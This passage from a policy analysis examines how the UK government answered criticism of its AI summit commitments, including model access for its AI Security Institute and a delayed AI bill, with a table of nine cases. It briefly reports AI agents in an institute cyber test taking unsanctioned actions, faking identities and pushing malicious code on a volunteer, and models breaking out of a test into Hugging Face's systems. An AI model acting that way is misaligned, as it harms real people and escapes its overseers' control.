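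Google's late reporting did not in itself break the Seoul commitments, under which companies would involve outside evaluators "as appropriate". PauseAI's background document accused Google of violating only the spirit of one commitment by reporting late, but of explicitly violating another by not stating whether governments took part. Google's statement to TIME partly remedied the second failure, so the exposure did get information out of the company.

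There is no sign that the letter prompted a response from the British government. Neither TIME nor Fortune printed an official reply, and Narayan's written answers on AI testing in October 2025, January 2026 and March 2026 do not mention it. This silence is weaker evidence of evasion than the July answers, because the signatories wrote to Google and asked ministers for nothing. A second letter, asking the technology secretary when the institute had received the model, would have been harder to ignore.

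The summit's hosts, the UK and South Korea, also seem not to have responded to the Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker. A web search found no reply from either government, though South Korea may have replied in Korean. The ITU did cite the tracker in its 2025 report on AI governance. The UK government last updated its page on the commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the companies' deadline, to add more signatories. In June 2026 the page still had no information on which signatories had complied.

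### The missing AI bill

The government also made a new promise in its January 2025 reply to the Commons committee. According to Wiggin, ministers would consult on binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI systems, and give the institute a basis in law. The technology department's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* described the planned legislation as building on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul.

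On 8 July 2025, Clark still said that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). By October the emphasis had changed. When an MP asked Narayan to assess the effect of making pre-release tests mandatory, the minister described the voluntary system and said the institute had tested over 30 models, but did not mention a bill (Parallel Parliament).

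In May 2026 the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked in the Commons where the AI bill was. Narayan replied that the government had a clear strategy, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and had delivered 75 per cent of it, according to Westminster Brief. The plan is a domestic programme to develop and use AI, so progress on it is little indication of whether the government will regulate the most powerful models.

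Narayan gave a better defence at the July hearing and argued that Britain had obtained early access to models by building an institute that companies wanted to work with. The minister knew of no country outside the United States that had obtained such access through a legal requirement. Narayan did not rule out legislation but thought any change should be judged by whether it would improve on the access Britain already had.

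This is a serious argument. Within three months, though, the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the institute, and British access stopped. A British law might not have prevented that, since the companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments. But the government could have made this case openly when it stopped mentioning the bill, instead of leaving MPs to ask what had happened to it.

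The government built a public dashboard where people can follow the action plan's progress, but the summit pledges have no equivalent. The dashboard is a self-report, and "75% delivered" depends on how officials count, but it gives critics an official account to dispute. The government could report progress on its summit pledges in the same way.

Ministers have also changed a promise before anyone asked about it. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament that the AI Security Institute's new name reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on", according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025). Yet the government had just ruled out a focus on bias, one of the institute's original subjects. This case is not among the nine because Kyle was announcing a change rather than answering a critic.

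### When something did change

Access to models improved after Politico's report of April 2024, but the evidence that the report caused the improvement is weak. By November, the British and American institutes were publishing joint pre-release tests. Companies may have wanted to avoid a second embarrassing article. But the British institute was also hiring more researchers during those seven months, and the two governments had announced a partnership on AI safety on 2 April, before the article appeared.

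The change came much sooner after exposure in the only American case. News that the White House would again let companies share new models with the British institute came 17 days after Politico exposed the restriction. This fits Terman's finding that governments tend to make concessions to allies. However, the White House had wanted American authorities to test the models first, so it may have lifted the restriction because they had finished. British officials could also have complained in private even without the article. Exposure is more likely to have caused the change here than in any of the other eight cases, but the evidence is only suggestive.

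The British institute changed its procedure after a problem that it disclosed itself. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of a cyber test in late July 2026. In the worst case, an agent created false online identities and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project. The institute would have had good reason to pause its riskiest tests and tighten its controls even if nobody outside had found out, so this case is weak evidence about the effect of exposure.

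### The nine cases

| Exposed | By whom | Gap | Official response | Kind | Evidence that exposure caused a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Politico | UK institute lacked early access to most companies' models | Joint pre-release tests published from November 2024 | Substance | Weak |
| May 2024 | Commons committee | No list of models tested or access refused | Details withheld in 2025 and 2026 | Silence | Weak; a minister named three companies in July 2026 |
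| February 2025 | The Midas Project | Ten of 16 companies had not fully kept their Seoul promise | None found | Silence | No change found |
| June 2025 | MPs | Google's reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Praise for Google's framework | Redefining | No change found |
| August 2025 | 63 parliamentarians | Google's reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro | None found; the letter was to Google | Silence | Google disclosed more; no government change found |
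| May 2026 | Liberal Democrat spokesperson | No AI bill | Progress on a different plan | Redefining | No change found |
| July 2026 | Charlie Maynard MP | Incomplete tests of new models | Minister disputed the criticism | Denial | No change found |
| August 2026 | The UK institute | Agents acted against real people during tests | Pause and tighter controls | Procedure | Weak; the incident is explanation enough |
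| September 2026 | Politico | White House held back models from the UK institute | Reversal reported 17 days later | Substance | Suggestive |

The table leaves out the British and American decisions not to sign the Paris statement, because refusing to sign does not break a commitment. It also omits how France, India and Switzerland responded to criticism of their summits, so their absence does not mean they failed to respond.

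Civil society gained more access between summits. Hickok and colleagues write that few groups took part at Bletchley, while in New Delhi organisers accepted civil society sessions into the main programme and let in the public. They also report that civil society was shut out on the day of the Indian prime minister's speech. India may have widened access because it learned from complaints about earlier hosts, or just because it wanted a very large event.

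### Did the conditions for exposure hold?

Research on human rights and other subjects suggests that exposure works best when there is a domestic audience, a specific pledge, repeated checks, a credible source and some consequence for ignoring it. The British cases had a strong domestic audience. MPs, peers and journalists all pressed the government, but mostly without success. Such an audience can evidently make a minister reply, but the minister can still avoid answering the question.

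Asking for specific information did not help much either. The Commons committee asked for specific facts, and the government withheld them. Repeated questions may have helped a little more, since Narayan named three companies after two years of questions about access. But when MPs asked about Google several times in the same fortnight, they received the same paragraph each time.

The critics' credibility varied. A government cannot easily dismiss a parliamentary committee as a hostile outsider, but Maynard's mistaken premise showed that a small error can let a minister avoid criticism.

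The British cases probably lacked, above all, serious consequences for ignoring criticism. The institute depends on companies' goodwill, so a minister who named a company for refusing access, or for breaking its Seoul promise, might lose the cooperation that makes the institute useful. A minister who stays silent faces only an awkward exchange in the Commons. In the American case, ignoring criticism had the worse consequences, because holding back models meant friction with a close ally.

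### Elections, incidents and new models

The promise of an AI bill is more likely a result of the 2024 election than a response to the Commons committee, which had urged the next government to be ready to legislate. Clark described the legislation as a manifesto commitment, and TIME reports that Kyle said during the campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. The US election may have helped to delay the bill. TIME cites reports from February 2025 that Britain had put off its plans in order to align more closely with the Trump administration.

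Incidents better explain what Britain did in autumn 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She requested an answer by 18 September and planned to publish it, but a web search found none.

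On 12 October the government announced a set of measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They include changes to legislation and a new incident response, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). The measures followed Onwurah's letter, but the letter may not have prompted them, since it was itself a reaction to the July breach and ministers had read the same news. In mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the institute still had no legal power to make companies share their models.

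New models can have a similar effect. As they get better at finding software flaws, governments have more reason to test them early and companies have more reason to want the help. Google's release schedule also partly explains its disclosures. In May 2025 it said it would publish a longer report on Gemini 2.5 Pro with the final version, and it published one in late June, two months before the parliamentarians' letter.

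The nine cases do not include the missing proposals on severe-risk thresholds, because nobody seems to have publicly asked a government what became of them. In January 2026 an MP asked whether Britain had established thresholds for weapons-related capabilities in frontier models, but did not mention the plan that ministers made in Seoul. Britain co-chaired that summit, and its ministers took between five and 13 days to answer the written questions described here. Any MP could therefore get an official reply about the proposals within about two weeks, though it might be a refusal.
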